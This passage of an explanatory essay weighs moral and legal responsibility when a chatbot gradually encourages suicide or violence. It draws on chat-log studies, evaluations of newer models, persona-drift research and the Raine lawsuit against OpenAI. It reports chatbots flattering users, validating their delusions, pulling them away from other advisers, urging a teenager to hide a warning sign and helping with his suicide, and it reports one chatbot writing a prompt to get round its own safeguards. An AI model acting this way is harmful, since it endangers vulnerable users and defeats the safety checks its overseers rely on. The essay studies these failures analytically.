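contribution of cause *i* = P(harm | cause *i*) ÷ [P(harm | cause 1) + … + P(harm | cause *n*)]

Each probability also assumes background conditions. In Kaiserman's example, a fire needed both a gas leak and a short circuit. The gas was so flammable that almost anything would have set it off, while the short circuit would have been harmless without the gas, so the leak contributed much more.

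Suppose, with invented figures, that a man's despair by itself made his suicide 8% likely and a friend's encouragement by itself made it 2% likely. The friend's contribution is then 2 out of 10, or 20%. Nobody could obtain such figures with any confidence, and the formula also has a problem with conversations, because its answer depends on how one counts the causes. If the same encouragement is counted as eight replies, each of which by itself made the death 1.5% likely, the replies together contribute 12 out of 20, or 60%. If the despair is counted as background instead of as a cause, the encouragement contributes 100%.

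Kaiserman acknowledges that the general idea doesn't depend on this formula. He also points out that responsibility depends on freedom and state of mind as well as causal contribution. A speaker who made a modest difference on purpose may therefore deserve more blame than one who made a large difference carelessly.

The proposal would fill a gap in suicide cases. Kaiserman says that a crime of intentionally contributing to a death would cover people who encourage others to kill themselves, and it would have given Carter's judge an option between acquitting her and finding that she had caused the death. However, the intent requirement would have to exclude people who contribute to a suicide without meaning to, as a cruel employer or a former partner may.

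Not everyone agrees that blame should depend on the size of the contribution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from Michael Zimmerman, in which several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. Zimmerman holds each of them fully responsible, because it would be strange if each became less responsible when more people joined in. Similarly, a speaker shouldn't be considered less responsible because he spread his encouragement over a hundred messages instead of ten.

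### What if no reply was wrong when sent?

A harder objection comes from Parfit's draft *What We Together Do* (1988), in which he withdrew his own claim about sets of acts. He distinguishes what a person ought to do given all the facts from what she ought to do given what she has reason to believe, and he ties blame to the second. If Hitler's parents had known the consequences, it would have been wrong for them to have a child, but they couldn't have known, so nobody should blame them. He applies this to groups as well: "If each is blameless, we cannot deserve blame."

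The same reasoning seems to apply to replies. If each reply was reasonable given what the speaker knew when he sent it, none of them was blameworthy, so there is no blame to add up. The death is then a misfortune, even if someone reading the transcript later can clearly see it coming.

The objection is right about some conversations. But a reply that looks acceptable on its own clears the speaker only if it was also acceptable given everything he had already heard and said. One speaker's replies also differ from the acts of a group's members. When Parfit asks what one person should do, he treats other people's acts as part of her circumstances. But a speaker is responsible for his own earlier replies, and he can decide what kind to give next.

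Five features of a conversation might show that something in it was blameworthy, though each can also be innocent: growing knowledge of the danger, steady movement in one direction, the displacement of other advisers, pressure against second thoughts, and missed chances to reverse course.

### Growing knowledge of the danger

The same words can become worse as the speaker learns more about the listener. Suppose a man tells his unhappy brother in March that he deserves some rest. In May the brother says he has been thinking about dying, and in June he mentions a date. Both times, the man repeats his remark. It was kind in March, but by June it is at best reckless, because the man has every reason to think his brother will hear it as permission. Blomberg's argument explains the change, since a speaker who knows his listener well can foresee the effect of his words.

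A friend who listens for months to a man thinking of suicide may know more about the danger than anyone else. Her growing knowledge doesn't turn listening into encouragement if she never says anything in favour of the act. She may have other duties, such as telling his family, and may be at fault if she neglects them. But people who are thinking of suicide need someone who will listen, and if knowledge alone were enough for blame, friends would learn to stop asking questions.

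Growing knowledge therefore only partly answers the objection. It can make the later replies individually wrong, but it doesn't make the series worse than those replies.

### A steady direction

When many replies all favour the same thing, it is probably not by chance. Suppose a man's friend has a grievance against a colleague. Some weeks the friend wants revenge, and the man agrees with him. Other weeks the friend is ready to forget about it, and the man reminds him of what the colleague did. None of these remarks is shocking, but together they suggest that the man is steering his friend towards revenge, or at least doesn't care whether he takes it.

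A running coach might steadily encourage a runner for a year to enter a marathon, only for him to die during the race from a heart condition that no doctor had detected. Although she pushed him in one direction the whole time, she did nothing wrong, because she had no reason to foresee the danger.

A speaker can also be to blame without encouraging the act consistently. Carter argued against suicide for a long time before she argued for it, and Chail's chatbot encouraged his plan but also told him that his purpose was to live. It makes more sense to treat consistency as evidence of purpose or indifference than as a wrong in itself. An occasional discouraging reply shouldn't cancel that evidence if the speaker then goes back to encouraging the act.

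### Displacing other advisers

Kaiserman discusses *State v. Tally* (1894), an American case about blocking a warning. Four brothers rode to the next town to kill a man. Tally learned that someone was about to warn the man by telegram, and he ordered the telegraph operator not to send it. The brothers shot the man dead. Nobody could prove that the telegram would have saved the victim, but the court held that depriving him of "a single chance of life" was enough to make Tally an accomplice to murder.

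Talking a person out of seeing a doctor can have a similar effect. An uncle who persuades his depressed nephew to stop seeing a therapist and to hide his plans from his mother has removed two people who might have changed the nephew's mind. Whatever the uncle says next also carries more weight, because fewer people are left to contradict him. This is one way a series of remarks can do more harm than the same remarks would do separately. By turn 8 of Nora's invented conversation, when the chatbot told her it trusted her to know what was right, she had hardly anyone else's opinion to compare with the chatbot's.

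People are better off without some advisers. A friend who tells a man to avoid a brother who mocks his illness is probably doing him good. A person who becomes someone's only confidant because everyone else has drifted away hasn't pushed anyone out. The speaker's blame depends on whether they drove away people who could have helped and offered nothing in their place.

### Pressure against second thoughts

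A listener who hesitates shows that he is still deciding. If the speaker then reminds him of a promise or calls him a coward, it becomes harder for him to turn back. Kaiserman suggests that "encourage" and "persuade" suit a speaker who only contributed to what another person did, while "coerce" and "compel" suit one who left no reasonable alternative. A speaker who adds pressure can move from encouraging the listener towards coercing him.

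Gentle replies can also put pressure on someone. Suppose a man mentions his children whenever he has doubts about killing himself, and his companion gently answers each time that he had seemed so at peace with his decision. The companion is pushing him back towards suicide as surely as if it had shouted.

A speaker can also answer a listener's doubt before it leads her to change her mind. When Nora asked at turn 6 if she was being selfish, she may have been looking for a reason to stop, and the chatbot assured her that she had thought carefully. That reassurance might not count as a cause under the reasoning in Carter's case, but it seems morally no better than a last-minute order.

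Pressing someone to stick to a dangerous decision can be innocent, though. Suppose a woman begs her father not to back out of a heart operation. She knows that it might kill him, and it does, but it was his best chance of staying alive. If she had threatened never to see him again, we might criticise her for overriding his wishes, but we still wouldn't blame her for wanting him to have the operation.

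### Missed chances to reverse

A long conversation gives the speaker many chances to change course. Gardner thinks that failing to prevent a wrong can make a person complicit in it, depending on, among other things, their relationship to the wrongdoer and how much they know. Someone who has encouraged an act for weeks is unusually well placed to prevent it, because he has the listener's trust and knows the reasons he has supplied. He also helped create the danger, which is why the judge found that Carter had a duty to get help.

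Missed chances best show that blameless replies can add up to something blameworthy. Suppose a volunteer counsellor is exchanging messages with a man who has hinted at suicide. She has good reason to wait before asking directly whether he is safe, because he has only just begun to trust her. She could reasonably wait one more message, and then another, since she will probably have another chance in a minute. But if she talks to him for three hours and never asks, she has failed him, even though there was no particular message at which she had to ask. Similarly, a parent can reasonably put off a child's vaccination on any given day, but shouldn't keep putting it off for years.

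A sceptic may be right that one of the delays must have gone too far, even if nobody can tell which. But someone who searches the transcript for that message won't be able to identify it, and will have to judge the conversation as a whole to see that anything went wrong.

People aren't to blame for failing to use an opportunity they never really had. A friend may answer a sad message without any sign that it will be the last. Another may ask a man three times whether he is safe and be told each time that he is. If he is lying and she has no reason to suspect it, she has used the opportunities she had.

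## What do chatbots do in long conversations with people in danger, and why do they drift?

Volunteers on crisis lines learn to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help, and tell them where to find it. Nora's chatbot never does any of this. Saltz and Leibowicz describe this common method, called QPR for "question, persuade, refer." They also note that AI companies haven't agreed on what a chatbot should do in a crisis, so researchers measuring how real chatbots behave have to choose a standard themselves.

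### Replies to 151 crisis disclosures

The most detailed evidence comes from people who believe a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 such users, who volunteered through a survey or the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. The researchers included only logs that showed signs of delusion. One user claimed to have invented faster-than-light travel, and another planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025.

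The logs contain 391,562 messages. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. This was too much to read closely, so the researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm, and used a version of Google's Gemini 3 to look for them. Gemini read each message along with the three before it and scored how well the message fitted a definition from 0 to 10, and only high scores counted. Two researchers then checked every user message that Gemini had marked as a crisis disclosure. They kept 69 of the 81 marked as suicidal and 82 of the 133 marked as violent.

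| What the chatbot did in the next few messages | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because a chatbot could do several of these things after one disclosure. Acknowledging the user's feelings is usually good practice. The other two rows are worrying, especially for violence, which the chatbots encouraged about twice as often as they discouraged.

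One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him. Someone who read only the first half of that reply might think the chatbot was trying to delay him.

The paper gives two different rates for encouraging violence. In its table, the chatbot soon sent at least one message that suggested or facilitated violence after 33.3% of violent disclosures. Elsewhere, the text gives a rate of 17% for what seems to be the same measure, without defining it. The 17% is probably a mistake, since the rate for discouraging violence was 16.7%, which rounds to 17%.

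Even the 33.3% figure is uncertain. When human raters checked ten messages that Gemini had marked as facilitating violence, they agreed with only three. That error rate would put the true figure nearer one in ten than one in three, but it may well not apply here, because the ten messages came from anywhere in the logs and Gemini's label is more likely to be right when the user has just talked about killing someone. The raters also agreed with only three of ten labels for discouraging violence, so the figure for discouraging violence may also be too high.

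The disclosures also came from very few people. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more violent messages, and only three sent five or more suicidal ones. The researchers looked for users who had come to harm, so the study can show what happens when conversations go badly, but not how often they do or whether the replies caused the harm. Even clinicians find suicide very hard to predict, and Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four in a hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

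The logs contain something close to the displacement of other advisers discussed in the previous section. In 17 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed at least five times to understand or support the user in a way that other people didn't. Such claims made up about 8% of the chatbots' messages.

### Have newer models improved?

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from 18 of these users' logs. For each user message in an excerpt, the researchers gave a newer model everything up to that point, including the original chatbot's replies, and collected one new reply. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored that reply. The researchers then discarded it, so the input for the next user message contained the original chatbot's reply instead of the newer model's.

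This tests how a model continues a conversation that has already gone wrong. It can't show whether the model would have let the conversation get that far, or how the user would have responded to a better answer.

| Share of replies that: | Discouraged self-harm | Discouraged violence | Facilitated self-harm | Facilitated violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | 28.0% | 19.1% | 7.0% | 14.6% |
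| GPT-4o, run again | 30.0% | 7.2% | 3.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 51.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.4% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 7.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Each column uses a different set of excerpts, and not every reply in them needed to discourage anything, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for judging whether a model did well enough. The excerpts for discouraging self-harm came from only six users, and those for discouraging violence came from only four.

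The first row is a misleading baseline for measuring progress. The researchers picked these excerpts because the original chatbot had behaved in the ways they wanted to test, so almost any new set of replies would look different. When they ran GPT-4o again, it endorsed delusions, claimed sentience or behaved in similar ways in 50.3% of replies, compared with 86.2% in the original logs. A fairer comparison is between models that all answered the same excerpts afresh. By that measure OpenAI's models improved greatly, with GPT-4o endorsing the user's delusion in 36.7% of replies and GPT-5.4 in 1.2%.

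Newer or larger models weren't always better, though. GPT-4o did worse on delusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or claimed a special bond about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. All these companies have since released newer models, so the table is already partly out of date.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, had the lowest rate of sycophancy in the test and never facilitated self-harm, but it hardly ever discouraged self-harm either. A company that checked only for harmful statements would give it an excellent score, but would also pass the volunteer counsellor in the previous section, who talks to a man for three hours and never asks if he is safe.

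Products built for companionship did much worse than most general-purpose chatbots in a separate test. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each with the public versions of six products. A language model played the user as one of six characters, ranging from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. The character was thinking about suicide in half the conversations and planning it in the other half.

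The researchers then used GPT-5.4 to look for nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as shaming the user, discouraging professional help or making suicide sound peaceful. They counted a conversation as seriously harmful if it contained at least five instances. By that measure, 76.7% of conversations with Replika, the app that Jaswant Singh Chail used, were seriously harmful. The rates for three characters on Character.AI, a rival companion service, ranged from 85.0% to 92.5%, and the character with the highest rate was called "Therapist". Among the general-purpose chatbots, the rate was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.

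Six experts, some of them clinicians, reviewed the definitions of these behaviours separately from GPT-5.4's labels. The characters also lived in Singapore and wrote partly in Singlish, which some models may handle better than others. Still, errors of that kind can't easily explain such a wide gap between the best and worst products.

Warmth was a poor guide to safety. The companion apps often listened without judgment, but they gave a crisis line or an urgent referral in only 5.4% of their conversations with characters who were thinking about suicide, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. Recognising the danger wasn't enough to prevent harm either. Grok's replies adequately recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet almost the same proportion of its conversations were seriously harmful. If a person saw the danger and carried on like that, it would look like recklessness.

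### When safeguards appear and whether they last

Liao and colleagues don't report when safeguards usually appeared or how long they lasted, but they do give examples. When the 13-year-old character opened by saying that everyone would be better off without her, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked in their first reply whether she was thinking of hurting herself. Later in her conversation with Gemini 3.1 Pro, she said that she wanted to disappear, and the chatbot called this "a desire for peace" and suggested distractions. Nora's chatbot gives a similar reply at turn 5, when it says it makes sense for a way out to feel like relief.

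In another example, a man described his plans to a Character.AI companion for most of the conversation. A content filter finally interrupted at turn 18. At turn 19 the companion resumed where it had left off, and it never mentioned a crisis line. The filter had blocked one exchange, but the rest of the conversation was still in the model's context.

When a user moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, GPT-5.5's average number of harmful instances per conversation fell from 3.0 to 1.3, as might be expected if safeguards strengthen with risk. The average rose from 8.9 to 15.1 for Grok and from 6.0 to 18.0 for Replika. The judging model may detect harm more easily when the user is explicit, which could explain part of the rise.

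None of this shows drift, because thinking and planning took place in separate conversations rather than at the beginning and end of one, and every conversation had 20 turns. To find out whether length matters, researchers need to keep the latest messages the same and vary how much conversation comes before them.

Moore and colleagues' *DelusionEval* comes closest to doing this. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same kind of excerpts, but added earlier messages from the same conversation before them. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with no added messages, and in 41.1% with 350 added messages, or roughly 175 turns.

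They also estimated the effect of each additional 100 messages, after allowing for how often the earlier replies already contained the behaviour in question:

- Expressions of affection or a special bond rose by about 6 percentage points.
- Delusion-related behaviour rose by about 4 points.
- Discouragement of self-harm or violence fell by about 4 points.
- Sycophancy and the facilitation of harm showed no clear change.

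The last result is surprising because GPT-5.4 didn't show sycophantic drift. After hundreds of messages, the model objected less but didn't flatter users more, which fits missed chances to reverse course better than growing encouragement. Models did drift in the persuasion experiment from the first section, but there the simulated users were pressing them to agree, and a long conversation may not involve much of that pressure.

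Even this test doesn't completely isolate length. The extra messages also contain more of the user's delusions and more of GPT-4o's replies to them, so the content may matter more than the amount. A better experiment would also add 350 messages about an unrelated topic, such as cooking, and see if the result was the same. Only excerpts with at least 350 messages before them could be tested at that depth, so the 41.1% comes from fewer excerpts than the 30.0%.

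OpenAI had described this problem in an August 2025 statement, *Helping people when they need it most*. It said that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew. For example, it said ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but give an answer that broke its rules after many messages over a long time. GPT-5.4, released the following March, still had this weakness.

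### Why chatbots start out agreeable

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further on ratings of its replies, which makes it more likely to give the kinds of replies that were rated highly. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, the model will learn to agree.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model so flattering that the company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it thought this had weakened another signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but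 OpenAI went ahead because its standard tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like the model.

Ratings like these usually reward how a reply feels at the time. Someone who is angry with his brother may give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes his side, and he is unlikely to change the rating a month later, after the two have stopped speaking.

Training on approval explains why a chatbot agrees so readily at turn 1, but it can't explain on its own why the chatbot behaves differently at turn 200. The model doesn't normally learn anything new during a conversation, so the difference comes from the text it is responding to, which by then includes the earlier turns.

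### How the conversation changes the next reply

Part of that text is the model's own earlier replies. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly will tend to match the conversation so far, whether it is intimate or mystical. The replay test, which presented GPT-4o's replies to newer models as their own, offers some indirect evidence of this. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed the delusions in those replies, but 41.1% of its own replies to excerpts with mystical content still used themes such as awakening or cosmic consciousness. It seems to have picked up the tone more readily than the beliefs, though some of the tone will have come from the users' messages.

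Users and chatbots also match each other. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, a chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so. Conversations also tended to continue for more than twice as many messages after either side expressed romantic interest. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and been more romantic.

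Some models write notes to themselves before they answer, and these can show how a conversation's style affects the model's safeguards. In the replay test, a large Qwen model's notes often treated the conversation as creative writing or role play, and therefore as allowed by the safety rules. In one case, the model wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that within the story the user's love had brought it to life, although the user may not have known that it was a story.

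Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this kind of change inside the model. A language model produces long lists of numbers called activations as it generates text, and these represent what it is processing. The researchers had three models play 275 roles, including consultants, ghosts and prophets, and recorded the average activations for each role and for the models' normal behaviour as a helpful assistant. They then subtracted the average of the roles from the normal average to get a direction, which they called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

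The researchers then used other models to simulate users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when the user wanted help with coding or writing, but moved away from it when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about whether they were conscious. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift, and it happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

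This drift made harmful replies more likely but didn't guarantee them. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a model a role in the first turn and asked it for something harmful in the second. The model complied more often the further the role had moved it from its usual character (a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). But the angel and demon roles moved it about equally far, and it complied more often as the demon.

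A model may drift into an unusual character mainly because a distressed user keeps sending distressed messages, each with roughly the same effect, rather than because the model builds up momentum. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. In one conversation, a user made a model play a criminal, and it complied with harmful requests. A run of ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back to its normal range, and it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

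Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift, using a method called activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and corrects the activations whenever they fall below it:

new activations = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

*h* stands for the original activations, *v* is a vector of length one along the axis, *h*·*v* is the current position along the axis, and τ is the minimum position. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 7, the formula subtracts nothing. If the position is 2, the last part of the formula comes to −3, and subtracting it moves the position up three units to 5 without changing anything else about the activations.

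Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in a test where users told the model to play a harmful character, without lowering the model's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. The evidence for vulnerable users is limited to a handful of examples. In one, a simulated user grew attached to Meta's Llama 3.3 model, stopped wanting to talk to anyone else and spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, Llama identified the signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

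These results are promising, but they come from fairly small models that anyone can download. The researchers didn't test the larger models behind the most popular chatbots or involve real users. Capping also helps only if the model's usual character is good. If GPT-4o's usual character in late April 2025 was that of a flatterer, capping would have made it flatter users more consistently.

### What memory adds

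The stored profiles that Jain and Park linked to greater agreement can carry a pattern from one conversation into the next. If a woman's profile records that she has found her family unsupportive, the model may side with her against her sister in its first reply in a new chat, without her having to persuade it again.

Some users carry a chatbot's personality into new chats so that they don't have to start again. One person in the chat-log study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into several new conversations and kept refining it.

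Neither the replay test nor the Assistant Axis experiments included memory. This may be one reason GPT-4o behaved better in the replay than in the original logs. The way researchers chose the excerpts and any hidden instructions ChatGPT gave the model at the time may also have contributed. Tests without memory may therefore make some products look safer than they are.

### What ten agreeing replies can do to a belief

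The explanations so far concern the model, but the user changes too. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1% chance that his colleagues are plotting against him. He describes an incident at work to a chatbot, which agrees that it sounds suspicious. He treats the chatbot's agreement as fairly good evidence and doubles the odds. The next day, the same thing happens with another incident.

A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99. Doubling the odds ten times multiplies them by 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 1,024, so after ten replies they are 1,024 to 99:

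1,024 ÷ (1,024 + 99) ≈ 91%

He reaches 24% after five replies and passes 50% at the seventh. He follows the same rule each time, and by his own estimate no single reply moves him very far.

His mistake was to double the odds each time the chatbot agreed. How much a reply should change the odds depends on how much more likely the chatbot is to agree if the plot is real than if it isn't. Doubling makes sense for an adviser who agrees 80% of the time when a suspicion is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. A chatbot that always agrees is just as likely to agree when there is no plot, so its replies shouldn't change the odds. After ten replies, he should still think there is a 1% chance that the plot is real.

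A little suspicion of the chatbot would have protected him. If he had started by allowing a 1% chance that it agrees with everybody, and otherwise trusted it like the 80% and 40% adviser, ten agreements in a row would have left him about 10% sure he was right, not 91%. An honest adviser is unlikely to agree ten times in a row even with someone who is right, so each new "yes" would have made him doubt the chatbot more.

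Someone can reason perfectly well and still go wrong if he starts with false assumptions about the source. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) formalize this concern in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They simulated ideal Bayesians, users who always update their beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require, and found that sycophancy could lead even them into delusion. Spiralling therefore doesn't have to be a sign of stupidity or illness.

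Real people don't multiply odds, and nobody has measured how much a typical user's belief moves with each reply. But people often make the man's other mistake, which was to count ten replies as ten separate pieces of evidence. All the chatbot's information about his colleagues came from him, so its replies couldn't independently confirm his suspicion. As he becomes more certain, he also stops asking the chatbot whether there is a plot and starts telling it that there is one, which makes the model even less likely to generate a reply that questions the idea.

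## Who can be at fault when the encourager is a program?

No court can put a chatbot on trial. A program isn't a legal person, has no money to pay damages, and imprisoning it would serve no purpose. In 2024, after a chatbot on its website gave a passenger wrong information about fares, Air Canada tried to avoid liability by suggesting to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found this a remarkable argument and made the airline pay.

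Employers are normally liable for what their staff do at work. If the law treated a chatbot as an employee, a family suing the company over their son's death would only have to show that the chatbot had wronged him. Because the law doesn't, the family has to show that people were at fault, such as in how they designed the product, what they told users about its dangers, or how they supervised its conversations.

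The courts that dealt with Michelle Carter and Inyoung You struggled to say which words had caused a death. A family that sues over a chatbot's design doesn't have to pick out a fatal reply, because a design defect is a lasting feature of the product. A car is defective if its brakes fade on long descents, even if they work every time someone tests them in a car park. OpenAI described a similar problem in August 2025, when it said that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The family must still prove that the defect caused the death, and the user's own decision is as much of an obstacle to that as it was in the older cases.

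### The available claims

Most of the lawsuits combine several claims from tort law, the law of civil wrongs. Some add consumer protection claims, and state officials have begun to consider criminal charges.

| Claim | What the accuser has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product | An unsafe design caused the harm, even if nobody was careless | Is a chatbot a product? |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or could have known of a danger and didn't tell users | Would a warning have changed anything? |
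| Negligence | The company had a duty to take care and broke it | Does it have a duty to prevent a user's suicide or crime? |
| Negligent entrustment | The company let someone use its product when it had reason to think him dangerous | What did it know about that user? |
| Consumer protection | The company misled customers or treated them unfairly | The remedy may not compensate anyone for a death |
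| Crime | Someone acted with a guilty mind, beyond reasonable doubt | Whose mind? |

Families plead wrongful death in nearly all the suits over deaths. This claim lets close relatives sue for their own loss, but they still have to prove one of these wrongs.

California, where most of the suits are, has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. According to Ayanian, Adam Raine's parents argue this about ChatGPT. Under the second, once the family has shown that the design caused the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The second test seems better suited to a chatbot's warmth, which helps many people and endangers some.

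Both tests assume that there is a product. Product liability developed around physical goods, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes California's courts as at a crossroads on the same question for social media. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in their design of addictive features. The verdict encouraged people who want to sue over software, but it doesn't settle what counts as a product, because negligence also applies to services.

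Negligence claims face a separate obstacle, which is showing that the company had a legal duty to the user. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. The court worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering help. A chatbot company could make a similar argument about a general-purpose product that was never presented as a therapist. But the church hadn't created the danger, whereas the families say that OpenAI did, by building a product that fosters dependence and then agrees with despairing users. The judge in Carter's case used similar reasoning when he held that she had a duty to get help because she had put Conrad Roy in danger.

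Negligent entrustment is the claim one might bring against a man who lends his car to a drunk friend. The law firm Edelson PC makes this claim in its *Complaint* (2026), filed for a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The claim lets a court act before anyone dies. It also suits long conversations because it depends on what a company could have learned about a particular user.

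### Adam Raine's seven months with ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The conversations alleged in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* develop much like Nora's invented one, but end much further along the scale from informing to coercing.

| When | What the family alleges | What it would amount to |
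|---|---|---|
| From September 2024 | Adam used ChatGPT for homework, hobbies and thinking about university. | Ordinary help |
| Late autumn 2024 | He wrote that it calmed him to know he could end his life. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an escape. | Validating |
| Undated | He said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. It replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see". | Displacing another adviser |
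| From January 2025 | It discussed methods of suicide with him. | Assisting |
| March and April | He uploaded photographs of injuries from self-harm. It recognised them and carried on talking. | A missed chance to reverse |
| Undated | He wanted to leave a sign in his room so that someone would stop him. It asked him not to. | Pressure against second thoughts |
| Five days before he died | It told him he did not owe his parents his survival, and offered to draft a note. | Encouraging and assisting |
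| April 11 | It helped with his final preparations. | Assisting |

The reply from late autumn is almost the same as Nora's turn 5. Unlike Nora's chatbot, ChatGPT allegedly also gave Adam practical help. Even Minnesota's courts would let the state punish a person for such help. A court could therefore find for the family without deciding whether gradual encouragement alone would have been enough.

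The family blames OpenAI's decisions about the model's rules. Until May 2024, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to refuse requests involving self-harm. Days before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced this rule with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood" and never to change the subject or leave the conversation. In February 2025, it allegedly stopped listing suicide and self-harm as forbidden content and told the model to take extra care.

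A jury may find those changes less damning than the family's lawyers do. Crisis volunteers also keep people talking, and a flat refusal could also hurt a frightened teenager. The lawyers have a stronger argument about another rule, which they say required the model to assume the best about users and barred it from asking what they meant. A model that followed such a rule would assume the best about Adam each time he wrote, whatever he had told it the night before.

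The lawyers also criticise how OpenAI tested GPT-4o. In August 2025 the company published results for the model alongside those for its successor, GPT-5. GPT-4o got a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions in single prompts, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The longer test may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole difference. The lawyers infer that OpenAI ran only the single-prompt test before releasing GPT-4o for long conversations. If so, the company would have overestimated the model's safety.

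### OpenAI's reply to the Raines

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Adam had told the chatbot that he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

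His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT. They don't defeat the claim, because people who carelessly injure someone vulnerable generally have to pay for the result, even if a stronger person would have been unharmed. The family may also argue that a user who writes about years of suicidal thoughts has disclosed the danger, and that every later reply should have taken it into account.

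California law on suicide is a bigger obstacle. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), an appeal court treated suicide as the dead person's own act, which breaks the causal chain. The exceptions are when the defendant's negligence left the person unable to resist the impulse, or when the defendant meant to cause them serious distress. Nobody seriously suggests that OpenAI wanted Adam to suffer, so his parents may have to show that he couldn't resist, or persuade the court that the 1960 rule shouldn't protect a company whose product contributed to the decision. Other families can avoid the problem of earlier illness. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness as well as his suicide, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

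The exchange about leaving a sign in Adam's room may be the Raines' best evidence on causation. If it happened as they say, Adam was looking for someone to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him to keep his plan hidden. This is the case's closest parallel to Conrad Roy getting out of the truck.

The hundred referrals are OpenAI's best evidence because they show that the chatbot didn't push steadily in one direction. A friend who had urged a boy to get help a hundred times would seem much less culpable than Carter. But each referral also shows that the software had detected a risk, which weakens OpenAI's claim that the danger was hard to see. The referrals' effect also depends on what came next. If ChatGPT gave a crisis number in one sentence and encouraged Adam to confide in the chatbot in the next, the referral may have done little more than satisfy a rule.

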